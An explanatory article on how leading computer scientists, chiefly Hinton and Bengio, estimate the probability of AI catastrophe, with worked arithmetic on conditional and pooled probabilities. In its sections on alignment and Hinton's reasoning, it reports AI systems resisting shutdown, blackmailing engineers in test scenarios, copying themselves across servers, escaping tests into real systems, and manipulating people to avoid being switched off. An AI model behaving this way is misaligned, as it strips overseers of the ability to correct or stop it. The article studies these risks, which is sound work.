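# Probabilities of AI Catastrophe Stated by Deep Learning Pioneers and Other Leading Computer Scientists

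## Who the scientists are and what a stated probability means

Several of the computer scientists who built modern artificial intelligence have publicly estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe for humanity. Their estimates range from above one half to practically zero, and a few of them expect AI to replace humanity but don't consider that a loss. An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a comparably severe and lasting loss, caused by AI. Researchers often call a person's estimate of this probability their p(doom), an informal term that people often use for different events.

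### The people

The best-known of these scientists are Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, kept working on neural networks through decades when most of the field had given up on them, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, founded the research institute Mila and later LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. LeCun developed the convolutional network, a design that made computers good at recognising images. He led AI research at Meta for years and then founded the company AMI Labs.

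Andrew Barto and his former doctoral student Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for their work on reinforcement learning and co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Jürgen Schmidhuber co-invented the LSTM, a type of neural network that dominated speech recognition and translation before today's language models. Andrew Ng co-founded the Google Brain research team and taught machine learning to a huge audience online. Fei-Fei Li led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which deep learning had its breakthrough in 2012. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto are younger researchers in the same field.

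The rest come from elsewhere in computer science or from neighbouring fields. Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote the standard textbook on AI as a whole. Scott Aaronson works on the theory of quantum computing, Grady Booch on software engineering and Rodney Brooks on robots (he co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner). Melanie Mitchell studies abstraction and analogy in people and machines. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has criticised deep learning for many years.

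### How the systems work, and what might go wrong

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, arranged in layers, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. Developers run a training program that repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired one and slightly adjusts all the numbers to reduce the error, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Deep learning is this method applied to networks with many layers. To make a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, developers train a network to predict text and then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Much of the further training is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, receives a score, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions, such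 as running a program, reading the result and trying again.

Developers choose the data and the scores used in training, and training produces the network's inner workings. Alignment is the task of making the resulting system's goals and behavior match what people intend. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) explain why even well-meaning developers may fail at it. The score usually captures only part of what people want, so a system can learn to score well without doing what they intended. Training also never covers every situation, so a system whose behavior looked right before release can behave wrongly in use.

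A system can reach almost any final goal more easily if it stays switched on and has money, computers and influence. Researchers call staying on and gaining such resources instrumental subgoals, and a system could pursue them without malice. Bengio and colleagues write that a capable system might do so by winning people's trust, acquiring funds, forming coalitions with people and other AI systems, and copying itself across servers around the world. If this went far enough, the result would be loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. This could also happen without any system seeking it, if competing companies, governments and armies hand over decisions to AI because human checking is slow and expensive.

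Misuse is a separate danger, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example by designing a pathogen. Some estimates of p(doom) include misuse, while others cover only loss of control.

Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, roughly AI that is much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release for a campaign against building it, defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), a report on the same campaign, uses a much stronger definition, "vastly more capable than humans". Someone who expects AI to meet the first definition in five years may not expect it to meet the second for thirty.

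Bengio and colleagues conceded that some of the failures they feared, such as a system exploiting weaknesses in its own shutdown mechanism, had so far appeared only in theory or in laboratory experiments. Since then, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, disclosed within about a week of each other that some of their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). These incidents are evidence about the early steps of the argument, but they don't settle the later ones, in which nobody manages to stop the system. The scientists disagree most about those later steps.

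### What kind of number this is

A scientist who gives a "10 per cent" chance of AI catastrophe is reporting a subjective probability, a degree of belief based on arguments, analogies and experience with the systems. Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire from records of past fires, but no AI catastrophe has happened, and extinction could happen only once. There is no scientific way to determine the odds, as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess".

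The usual ways of giving a degree of belief a firm meaning work badly in this case. One is to treat it as betting odds. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 10 per cent should consider odds of nine to one fair, but the winner of a bet on extinction could not collect. Another is to check the forecaster's track record, since about ten of every hundred events given a 10 per cent probability should happen. Weather forecasters are tested this way daily, but AI scientists can be tested only on their other predictions.

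Subjective probabilities still have to obey arithmetic, so they are not arbitrary. Nobody can consistently think extinction more likely than "extinction or permanent loss of control", since the second includes the first. The chance of extinction by 2056 also cannot be smaller than the chance by 2036. A reader can therefore spot a contradiction without knowing anything about AI. Rough figures are informative too, because someone who says 20 per cent and someone who says one in a million disagree about the risk itself, even if neither figure is precise.

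### Event, horizon and condition

A stated probability is incomplete without the event (what happens), the horizon (by when) and the condition (what the speaker takes for granted). Suppose a professor tells a radio interviewer in 2026 that the risk from AI is "20 per cent". A listener who wants to know the chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 cannot work it out from this figure without knowing which event, horizon and condition the professor had in mind.

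| Event | Horizon | Condition | Chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 2036 | none | 20% |
| Extinction or permanent loss of control | 2100 | none | 2% |
| AI kills everyone | 2036 | somebody builds superintelligence by then | 6% |

The 2 per cent needs two further beliefs of the professor's. Say that half of the catastrophes in question are extinctions, and that a fifth of those extinctions would come by 2036. Then the sum is 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02. For the 6 per cent, write E for extinction by 2036 and S for the building of superintelligence by that year. The general rule is

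P(E) = P(E given S) × P(S) + P(E given not S) × P(not S).

If the professor gives superintelligence a 30 per cent chance of arriving in time and thinks weaker AI could not kill everyone, the overall probability is 0.20 × 0.30 + 0 × 0.70 = 0.06. Across the three cases, the same words on the radio give probabilities that differ by a factor of ten.

Conditions are probably the easiest part of a forecast to lose, because they feel too obvious to the speaker to repeat. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quoted Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026. He wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that if that happens, "most people could die". Without these two nested conditions, his warning about one course of action would read as a prediction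 of what will happen. He gave no probability for either condition.

### The collective statements

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and within months newspapers were covering the risk of extinction from AI, previously a topic for specialist forums. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to talk about it freely. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing this risk "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it at the launch, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*.

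Hinton, Bengio, Barto, Russell, Aaronson, Clune and Duvenaud all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. LeCun did not, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta, then LeCun's employer, had signed. Sutton, Schmidhuber, Ng, Li, Booch, Brooks, Mitchell and Marcus are not among the hundreds of names that the Center's page shows before its "Show More" button. Absence from the list is weak evidence of a scientist's views, since some people do not sign letters.

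The paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues followed in October 2023, and the journal *Science* published it on 20 May 2024. Besides Bengio and Hinton, its 25 authors include Russell and Clune but none of the other scientists introduced above. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors ask companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and want governments to be ready to license the most capable systems and to halt their development. They describe the worst case without giving a probability, writing that unchecked progress "could culminate in" a large-scale loss of life and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

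On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, launched a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the call. It soon had more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Hardin quotes Russell describing it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" for a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction.

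None of these three texts contains a probability, which helps explain why so many people could sign them. A scientist who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent can rank it with pandemics as comfortably as one who puts it at 50 per cent. A signature shows that the signer takes the danger seriously, but it shows very little about how likely the signer thinks it is.

Hinton and Bengio have continued to sign public statements about AI. On 28 September 2026 they were among more than 20 researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, who warned that AI that automates AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they again named the marginalisation or extinction of humanity as the extreme result. On 13 October both were among more than 400 scientists who asked for an international body to record every case in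 which an AI system escapes containment, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026). Neither report gives a probability.

### The resignation post of September 2026

The numbers reached the general public through a resignation post. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported two days later that his post had passed 150 million views. A very similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million.

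Coxon named an event and a time horizon but gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI "could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as Newport quotes him in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*. Hubinger's statement is unusually complete, with a clear event and horizon and no stated condition. His colleague Samuel Marks also backed Coxon but gave no number, and he described a wider event, "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", within the next few years.

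Some readers took the affair for marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. That explanation fits Coxon poorly, because he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. Marketing is harder to rule out as a motive for those who stayed, although admitting that their employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence would be an odd way to promote the company. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", while the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

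The size of the audience is not evidence that a claim is true or false. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that public anger about data centres had already made people receptive, and that true and false beliefs alike can spread in a cascade, where each repetition makes the belief seem more plausible.

People outside the laboratories took the percentages as a safety engineer's assessment. Axios compared them to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is fair about what people will tolerate but misleading about where the number comes from, because an aircraft engineer has tests and crash records to draw on, while Hubinger was judging something without precedent.

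The press also confused the events that the probabilities referred to. In that week's coverage, Lichtenberg gave Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent as the odds of "AI-driven catastrophe", while Axios gave it as the chance that AI causes human extinction. Neither said what period the figure covered.

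## Geoffrey Hinton: 10 to 20 per cent in public, above 50 per cent by his own reasoning

Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent is probably the most quoted estimate of AI risk, but it is lower than the one he reaches from the arguments alone. In 2024 he said that he actually thought the risk was above 50 per cent, and that he came down to 10 to 20 per cent because other people he knows think the danger is smaller. Reporters usually give the lower range without this explanation, and Hinton has given it as the probability of several different events.

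### His statements since 2023

| When and where | Figure | Event | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, CBS Mornings | "not inconceivable" | AI wipes out humanity | none |
| 2023 | about 10% | catastrophic consequences for humanity | none |
| 2024, video | above 50%, or 10–20% allowing for other people's views | "existential threat" | none |
| December 2024, BBC Today | 10–20% | AI apocalypse | none in his answer |
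| April 2025, CBS | 10–20% | AI takes control from people | none |
| July 2025, interview with Nicholas Thompson | 20% | catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years |
| August 2026, CNN | 10–20% | press accounts differ | none |
| September 2026, BBC Newsnight | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| October 2026, The Guardian | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | coming decades |

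Hinton gave the first of these interviews about five weeks before his departure from Google became news, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*. He committed himself to very little by saying "not inconceivable", since someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand could say the same. He gave his first number later that year. The source is 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a not entirely reliable commentary published on a Chinese news portal.

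Hinton's 2024 statement is the most informative, but people tend to quote only half of it. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for stopping the development of superintelligence. Its online supplement, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, quotes Hinton as thinking that the risk is "more than 50 percent" but leaves out the rest of his statement. He also said that he doesn't normally give this number, because others put the risk lower, and that 10 to 20 per cent was plausible once he took everybody's opinion into account. He added that humanity has a good chance of surviving. Newspapers mostly print only the 10 to 20 per cent.

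On the BBC's Today programme that December, the interviewer asked Hinton whether he had changed his mind about the one-in-ten chance of an AI apocalypse. Hinton said not really, and gave a range of 10 to 20 per cent. Sajid Javid, a former British chancellor who was in the studio, pointed out that the number was going up, and Hinton agreed that if it was moving at all, it was moving up. News outlets reported this as an increase, but he had already given the same range in the 2024 video, when his private figure was much higher, so it is hard to say whether he had become more worried.

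In April 2025 Hinton applied his 10 to 20 per cent to a different event, an AI takeover. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* gives the figure as the risk that AI will eventually take control, and Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, quotes him as saying there is a "10% to 20% chance that these things will take over". A takeover need not kill anyone, so his probability of extinction by this route could be lower, but he didn't say whether it was. He did say that the probability of a takeover is very likely above 1 per cent and below 99, and that "pretty much all the experts" could agree on that. At least one expert, LeCun, disagrees and puts the risk close to zero.

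Three months later he told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that there was a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, according to the session summary in dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). Other accounts define the 10 to 20 per cent differently. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humans after somebody develops superintelligence, which makes it a conditional probability. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, gives it as the chance of extinction within 30 years. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, calls the event "societal collapse". Making the estimate conditional on superintelligence probably changes it little, because Hinton regards superintelligence as more or less bound to come, but it could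 change a lot depending on whether the event is extinction or collapse.

On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, Victoria Derbyshire of BBC Newsnight asked Hinton about the claim that AI had a greater than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans within a decade. The figure came from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Hinton replied, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me." He added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) printed this quotation but wrongly reported that he had said "over 10%", and the Chinese commentary made the same mistake.

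Hinton told Derbyshire that it would be foolish to say 1 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's account. He also said that he used to think a catastrophe of this kind was 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less.

A 10 per cent risk within ten years is much more alarming than the same risk within thirty. If the danger were spread evenly over 30 years, a total of 10 to 20 per cent would mean about 3.5 to 7 per cent in the first ten. Hinton probably doesn't think of the danger as evenly spread. If it arrives with superintelligence, and superintelligence arrives sooner than he expected, the total can stay the same while most of it moves into the next decade. That would explain how he could repeat a similar figure for years and still become more worried about the near future.

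### How 50 per cent becomes 10 to 20

Hinton has published no rule for combining his own view with other people's, so the inputs below are illustrative. They show how much an honest adjustment for other people's views can change a probability estimate.

Suppose that his own estimate is 60 per cent and that the colleagues he respects say 1 per cent. The plain average is (60 + 1) / 2, or about 30 per cent, well above his public range. Another common method averages the odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 60 per cent becomes 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, and 1 per cent becomes 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.0101. The average here is the geometric mean, which for two numbers means multiplying them and taking the square root:

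√(1.5 × 0.0101) ≈ 0.123

Turning these odds back into a probability gives 0.123 / 1.123, or about 11 per cent.

The two methods differ in how sensitive they are to small probabilities. If the colleagues said one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the plain average would hardly move, while the average of the odds would drop to about 4 per cent. If they said 5 per cent, it would rise to about 22. With a private estimate of 60 per cent and colleagues between 1 and 5, averaging the odds gives roughly 11 to 22 per cent, close to the 10 to 20 per cent Hinton gives interviewers. But he may well have simply picked a range that felt fair to everyone.

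There is a decent case for Hinton's adjustment. When people with the same training and evidence disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake, and Hinton has no special way of knowing that it isn't him. His adjusted range is also unremarkable among researchers. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* cites a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended two of the main machine-learning conferences, in which 48 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

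The adjusted number can mislead people who use it as evidence. Imagine ten scientists, of whom five privately believe 60 per cent and five believe 1 per cent. If all ten take the geometric mean of the group's odds before they speak, they will all say 11 per cent, and the public will see a consensus where there is a deep split. Someone who then averages the experts' public statements counts the sceptics twice, once inside Hinton's figure and once in their own. The figure above 50 per cent is therefore the better measure of what Hinton's expertise adds to the debate, and the 10 to 20 per cent is better treated as his opinion of what a sensible person should conclude after listening to everybody. That opinion also depends on the views of the people Hinton knows, who are not a random sample of any group.

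### Why he thinks AI could take over

Hinton's case begins with the difference between computers and brains. Copies of a digital neural network hold the same numbers, so a company can run a thousand copies, give each one different material to learn from, and then combine the adjustments to those numbers so that every copy ends up with what all of them learned. People can't do this because each brain has its own wiring, and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head. A teacher has to pass on knowledge one sentence at a time. In a lecture at Queen's University in January 2026, Hinton argued that digital computation is inherently superior to biological computation and that this makes superintelligence inevitable, according to a summary of the talk, Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026).

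He doesn't expect a shortage of data to be an obstacle either. At a summit in New York in May 2026, he described how a language model could improve by thinking. It would reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion, and if that contradicted another belief, the inconsistency would serve as a signal for further training, without any new data. According to Lichtenberg, who reported the talk, Hinton compared this to AlphaGo, the Go program that learned by imitating experts and then far surpassed them by generating its own games.

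Someone who accepts all of this can still doubt the word "inevitable". A contradiction between two beliefs shows that one is false, but not which one. A proof can settle the matter in mathematics, and the result of the game can settle it in Go. In medicine or politics, it may take an experiment that lasts years, and a thousand copies of a system can't make a clinical trial run a thousand times faster. Being able to copy a digital system also helps the people in charge of it, because they can stop it, restore yesterday's version and run the same test on it a million times. They can't do any of this with a human employee. These are good reasons to expect uneven progress, and perhaps more time before AI overtakes people in the skills that matter for power, but they are weaker reasons to expect that it never will.

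Hinton's argument also depends on a claim about what an intelligent system would try to do, since intelligence alone would not make it dangerous. He thinks capable agents will acquire the instrumental subgoals of staying in operation and gaining control, and Rogelberg reports that he expects a superintelligent system to have a strong desire for both. An off switch would offer little protection because the system could talk people out of using it, a danger Hinton raised in autumn 2023 (Hogg 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*). He told the American programme 60 Minutes that such systems would be very persuasive, having learned from every novel ever written and "all the books by Machiavelli" (quoted in Fortune 2024). By July 2025 he could point to language models that had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown, although they had done so in test scenarios set up by researchers.

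The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a system will act to preserve itself because survival is useful for its goals. Staying switched on would help a chess program win, but chess programs don't resist being closed. A system might have to pursue goals persistently, across many situations and over long periods, before it acted to preserve itself, and developers could try to train systems that finish a task and then stop. Hinton can reply that companies are paying for persistent systems, because an agent that gives up easily isn't worth much.

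Gary Marcus has criticized the idea on different grounds. After the New York talk, he wrote that researchers are not creating beings but "interactive fiction that is trained to predict the language of actual beings". On this view, a model that resists shutdown is reproducing a story about a machine that resists shutdown. Lichtenberg thinks much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right, but that seems to concede too much. Hinton may be wrong to believe that some chatbots already have subjective experience, but his argument about risk depends only on how they behave. If a model with access to a company's email acts out the part of a blackmailer, it still sends the engineer a threat.

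Hinton points out that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. On the Today programme, he compared AI to an adult and humanity to a three-year-old. He said on Newsnight that AI could do enormous damage without any physical action, because conversation alone would let it "cause complete chaos". He also mentioned cyberattacks and lethal viruses.

The comparison with children is weak evidence. All the cases Hinton has in mind involve animals that evolved to look after themselves and their offspring, and nobody designed them to serve the weaker party. Among adults, power doesn't follow intelligence very closely. Presidents command physicists who are much cleverer than they are, through laws, budgets and the loyalty of other people. Some of these tools might work on AI systems too, particularly if one system could check another. But the gap between a president and a physicist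 is tiny compared with the one Hinton expects, and the physicist can't make copies of himself. No one has experience of controlling something that much more capable, which is a reason not to be confident in either direction and fits the lower range at least as well as the higher one.

The last factor is competition, which Hinton has talked about more and more. In New York he compared the industry to warring bands of chimpanzees, from which he said people inherited their loyalty to the group and their nastiness towards outsiders. Companies now compete to build "the smartest possible AI that can do the most things", and he doubts that this selects for kindness. He said someone with stock options would build a huge computer and get on with it, while someone interested in the future of humanity would make many different bets in the hope of developing better beings. He complained to CBS that the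 large companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was already hardly any.

But competition can also favour safety. A company that sells an AI agent has good reason to make it do as customers ask, because few businesses will pay for software that ignores instructions. This pressure works well on faults that customers notice, but much less well on a fault that appears only once a system is powerful enough to avoid correction. Hinton himself argues that governments' interests coincide on one question, because none of them wants AI to replace humanity. He told Newsnight that he expects them to cooperate in the end, but he isn't sure they will do so in time.

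These reasons all support the same conclusion, but they don't determine a probability. A person could accept them all and say 10 per cent or 60, depending mostly on how well they expect people to respond. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* criticises estimates given as a single number for this reason. Someone may give a high number because they think catastrophe is nearly impossible to prevent, or because they think it is preventable but people won't bother, and the two beliefs call for very different action. Hinton seems closer to the second. He told CBS that a takeover becomes more likely if the world goes on treating AI mainly as a source of profit, so his 10 to 20 per cent is a kind of average over better and worse ways of handling it.

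### The "maternal instinct"

Since August 2025 Hinton has proposed that developers improve the odds by trying to make a superintelligence care about people, because he thinks it is hopeless to try to keep it as an obedient assistant. He told Rogelberg that AI systems "will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." A mother and her baby are the only example he can find of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

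The proposal would change only the second step of his argument. The system would still be far more capable than people and would still find survival and influence useful, but it would use them for the benefit of the people in its care. Such a disposition could also last, because a system that cared about people would have a motive to preserve that care when it modified itself. In the same way, a mother would refuse a pill that would stop her loving her child, because she wants the child to be safe. A system that merely put up with a rule imposed from outside might remove that rule at the first opportunity.

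To build an AI that cares about people, Hinton has suggested choosing the training data more carefully, since no one would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. He also wants companies to devote about a third of their computing power to safety research. 凤凰网's *AI教父辛顿公开反驳黄仁勋* (2026) reports that if Hinton could give a superintelligence a single overriding moral instruction, it would be "Be nice to people". None of this solves the basic difficulty of alignment, which is that a system could learn to look caring to whoever is scoring it without actually caring. Human maternal care evolved over millions of years, and nobody knows how to specify it. Hinton complains that hardly anyone is putting effort into making AI care about people. This is somewhat unfair to alignment teams such as Hubinger's, but Hubinger himself says that the industry has no reliable plan for superintelligence.

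The proposal also complicates Hinton's own numbers. If it worked perfectly, AI would be in charge, as parents are in charge of a baby, and people would be safe and well looked after. By the definition he used on CBS in 2025, that would count as AI taking over, so the probability of a takeover could go up while the probability of extinction went down. Some people would call such a future a catastrophe because humanity would have permanently lost the power to decide for itself. Hinton evidently regards it as the best available outcome, and not out of indifference to humanity. According to the Chinese commentary on his Guardian interview, he said that humans may be only a passing stage in the evolution of intelligence, but that on moral duties towards AI he is willing to be selfish and side with the humans.

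### The dispute with Jensen Huang

The best-known attack on Hinton's figure came from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI systems run on. In September 2026 Huang gave a series of interviews against what he called doomsday narratives. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports that he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and said they had no basis in science. On Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast, he said Hinton's 10 per cent was "not grounded on science" and that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". He thought such talk did damage by frightening young people away from college. 凤凰网's *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026) reports that he also said all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, with the failed forecast about radiologists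 as his main example.

Huang is right on the narrow point that Hinton's estimate is a guess, but Hinton had already called it a "wild guess" to CNN a month earlier, in August 2026, and on CBS in April 2025. Huang's complaint that a famous name makes an intuition look like a finding is also fair, but it applies more to the newspapers that drop the caveat than to Hinton, who keeps repeating it.

But Huang also gave a number, saying there is "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He has no more data than Hinton, and zero is a much bolder claim than 10 per cent, because it means that no evidence could change his mind. (It would also break the method of averaging odds, since a single estimate of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates are.) If Huang meant only that the risk is too small to worry about, he would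 still need an argument for that, and a scientist's poor record at forecasting the job market for radiologists doesn't show that the risk is small.

Hinton replied in The Guardian on 13 October that he wasn't predicting anything specific and only wanted to convey that the risk was serious (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He said people wouldn't get on a bus if they heard it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing, and that after an AI takeover "you don't get a second chance". He also pointed to that summer's incidents with AI agents as science fiction that had come true.

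Hinton's bus comparison shows why a rough number can be enough. A passenger would refuse to board at a risk of 10 per cent or 1 per cent, so it hardly matters that Hinton can't tell the two apart. But he still needs a rough estimate, because everybody would board at a risk of one in a hundred million. His warning carries weight only if the true risk is within a factor of ten or a hundred of what he says, so his reply does contain a vague forecast. The comparison also leaves out what the passengers would lose by staying at home. Hinton expects large benefits from AI in medicine and education, and someone who is seriously ill might accept a risk that a healthy person would refuse.

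He also said that since nobody can assess the risk scientifically, everyone goes by gut feeling, which tends to agree with their financial interests. That clearly fits Huang, who sells AI chips, but it doesn't hold up well as a general rule. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk both have enormous fortunes tied up in AI, yet Axios lists Amodei at 10 to 25 per cent for a catastrophic outcome and Musk at around 20. Huang could also be right about the risk even if his interests influence his view.

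By the start of December they were arguing about whether a scientist should say such things in public. Huang thought it irresponsible to frighten people with a figure that nobody can support. Hinton answered that the irresponsible researchers are those who believe AI may threaten human survival and keep quiet about it.

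## Yoshua Bengio: an estimate of 20 per cent built from separate steps

Yoshua Bengio reached an estimate close to Hinton's public range by multiplying probabilities, whereas Hinton adjusts his own view towards other people's. In July 2023 Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he "got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". ABC reported two of the probabilities he used, a 50 per cent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a more than 50 per cent chance that AI systems, or people themselves, would turn the technology against humanity at scale.

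Multiplying those two numbers gives more than 25 per cent, so at least one further step must have brought the total down to 20. The obvious candidate is the chance that people defend themselves successfully. If "more than 50" meant 51, defences would have to fail about 78 per cent of the time to give a total of 20, and if it meant 80, about half the time. Bengio had published a method that included this step a few weeks earlier.

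### The four-step poll

Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a blog post from June 2023, is a dialogue between a sceptic and someone who is worried. He wrote it partly for himself, because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He asks readers to put a probability on each of four statements before the arguments start, and again at the end.

| Statement | Taken for granted | Example value |
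|---|---|---|
| A. Within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford | no relevant new regulation | 0.5 |
| B. Someone deliberately gives such an AI an aim that would be catastrophic if achieved | the same, and A | 0.3 |
| C. Someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned | the same, and A | 0.3 |
| D. Existing defences prevent a catastrophe | the same, A, and B or C | 0.2 |

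By "superhuman" he means that the AI outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. Writing PA for the probability of A and so on, the risk is

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. With the example values, the chance that neither happens is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chance of at least one is 0.51. The whole product is then 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.8 = 0.204, or about 20 per cent.

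Only the 0.5 comes from Bengio, and it doesn't match the poll exactly, since he was talking to ABC about human-level AI and the poll asks about AI that is more capable and also cheap. The other three values are illustrations. He hasn't published his own, and quite different ones give the same total. Someone who puts B at 0.5, C at 0.6 and D at 0.5 also gets 20 per cent, but is much more pessimistic about human malice and much more hopeful about defence. That person would want governments to spend money on different things than someone who holds the illustrative values.

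Bengio's definition of catastrophe is also broader than what most people understand by p(doom). It includes outcomes in which a large fraction of humanity dies and outcomes in which "human rights and democracy are severely hurt". If he was using this definition when he spoke to ABC, his probability of extinction must be below 20 per cent, but he hasn't said how far below.

### What the multiplication leaves out

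Multiplying (1 − PB) by (1 − PC) is correct only if B and C are independent once A has happened, and they probably aren't. If anyone can run a superhuman AI without supervision, both malicious and careless instructions are likely, so B and C will tend to happen together or not at all. The effect is modest, and the ten-year limit on A matters more.

| Assumption changed | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
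| none | 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.8 | 20% |
| B and C always happen together | 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.8 | 12% |
| B and C never happen together | 0.5 × 0.60 × 0.8 | 24% |
| A has twenty years instead of ten | 0.95 × 0.51 × 0.8 | 39% |

The ten-year limit applies only to the arrival of affordable superhuman AI. B, C and D have no deadline, so the result is the chance that such AI arrives within ten years and leads to a catastrophe at some point afterwards. It excludes any catastrophe that follows from AI arriving later. This is a large omission on Bengio's own estimates, because in the same post he gives 5 to 20 years as his 95 per cent confidence interval for superhuman intelligence. On that view it is almost certain to exist within twenty years, and the last row of the table gives the result if A is then 95 per cent likely. Bengio didn't draw this conclusion himself, and the poll's requirement that the AI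 be cheap would lower the figure somewhat.

All four statements also assume that governments do nothing relevant, so the result is a conditional probability. Anyone who expects serious regulation should put the actual probability lower. The word "existing" in D seems to add a further condition by ruling out defences that people might build in the meantime, with or without AI's help. If the 20 per cent came from this poll, it describes a world that carries on as it was in 2023, and Bengio can campaign for laws without contradicting himself.

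D is easy to overestimate if a respondent pictures only a single attack. "Someone on Earth" could do B or C many times, and the defences have to hold every time. If the defences stop each attack with a probability of 95 per cent and there are twenty independent attacks, the chance of stopping all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

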